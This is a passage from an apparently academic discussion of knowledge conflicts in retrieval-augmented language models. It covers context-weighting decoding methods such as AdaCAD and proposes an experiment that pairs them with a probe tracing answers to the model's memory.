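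This method gives clearer evidence of cause than the others because it changes only the relative weight of the two sources, while the model, document and question stay the same. If a model ignored a correct document and the method makes it give the document's answer, then using the wrong source helped cause the error. But the method pushes every answer toward the document without judging either source, so it also pushes answers that were already right. Wang, Prasad and colleagues found in *AdaCAD* (2024) that a fixed push can make answers worse when the document and the model's memory agree, so they made its strength depend on how much the two predictions differ. This adjustment detects disagreement between the sources but still can't identify which one is right.

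Combining this method with the probe by Boer and colleagues would give a more direct test. Researchers could use only questions that come with a correct document, and push the model to favour the context only for answers that the probe traces to memory. For comparison, they would apply the same push to an equal number of answers chosen at random. If using the wrong source causes the errors, the targeted push should correct many more of them than the random one. Boer and colleagues suggest using the probe to trigger a second search or a check, but they haven't yet tested whether that makes answers more accurate.
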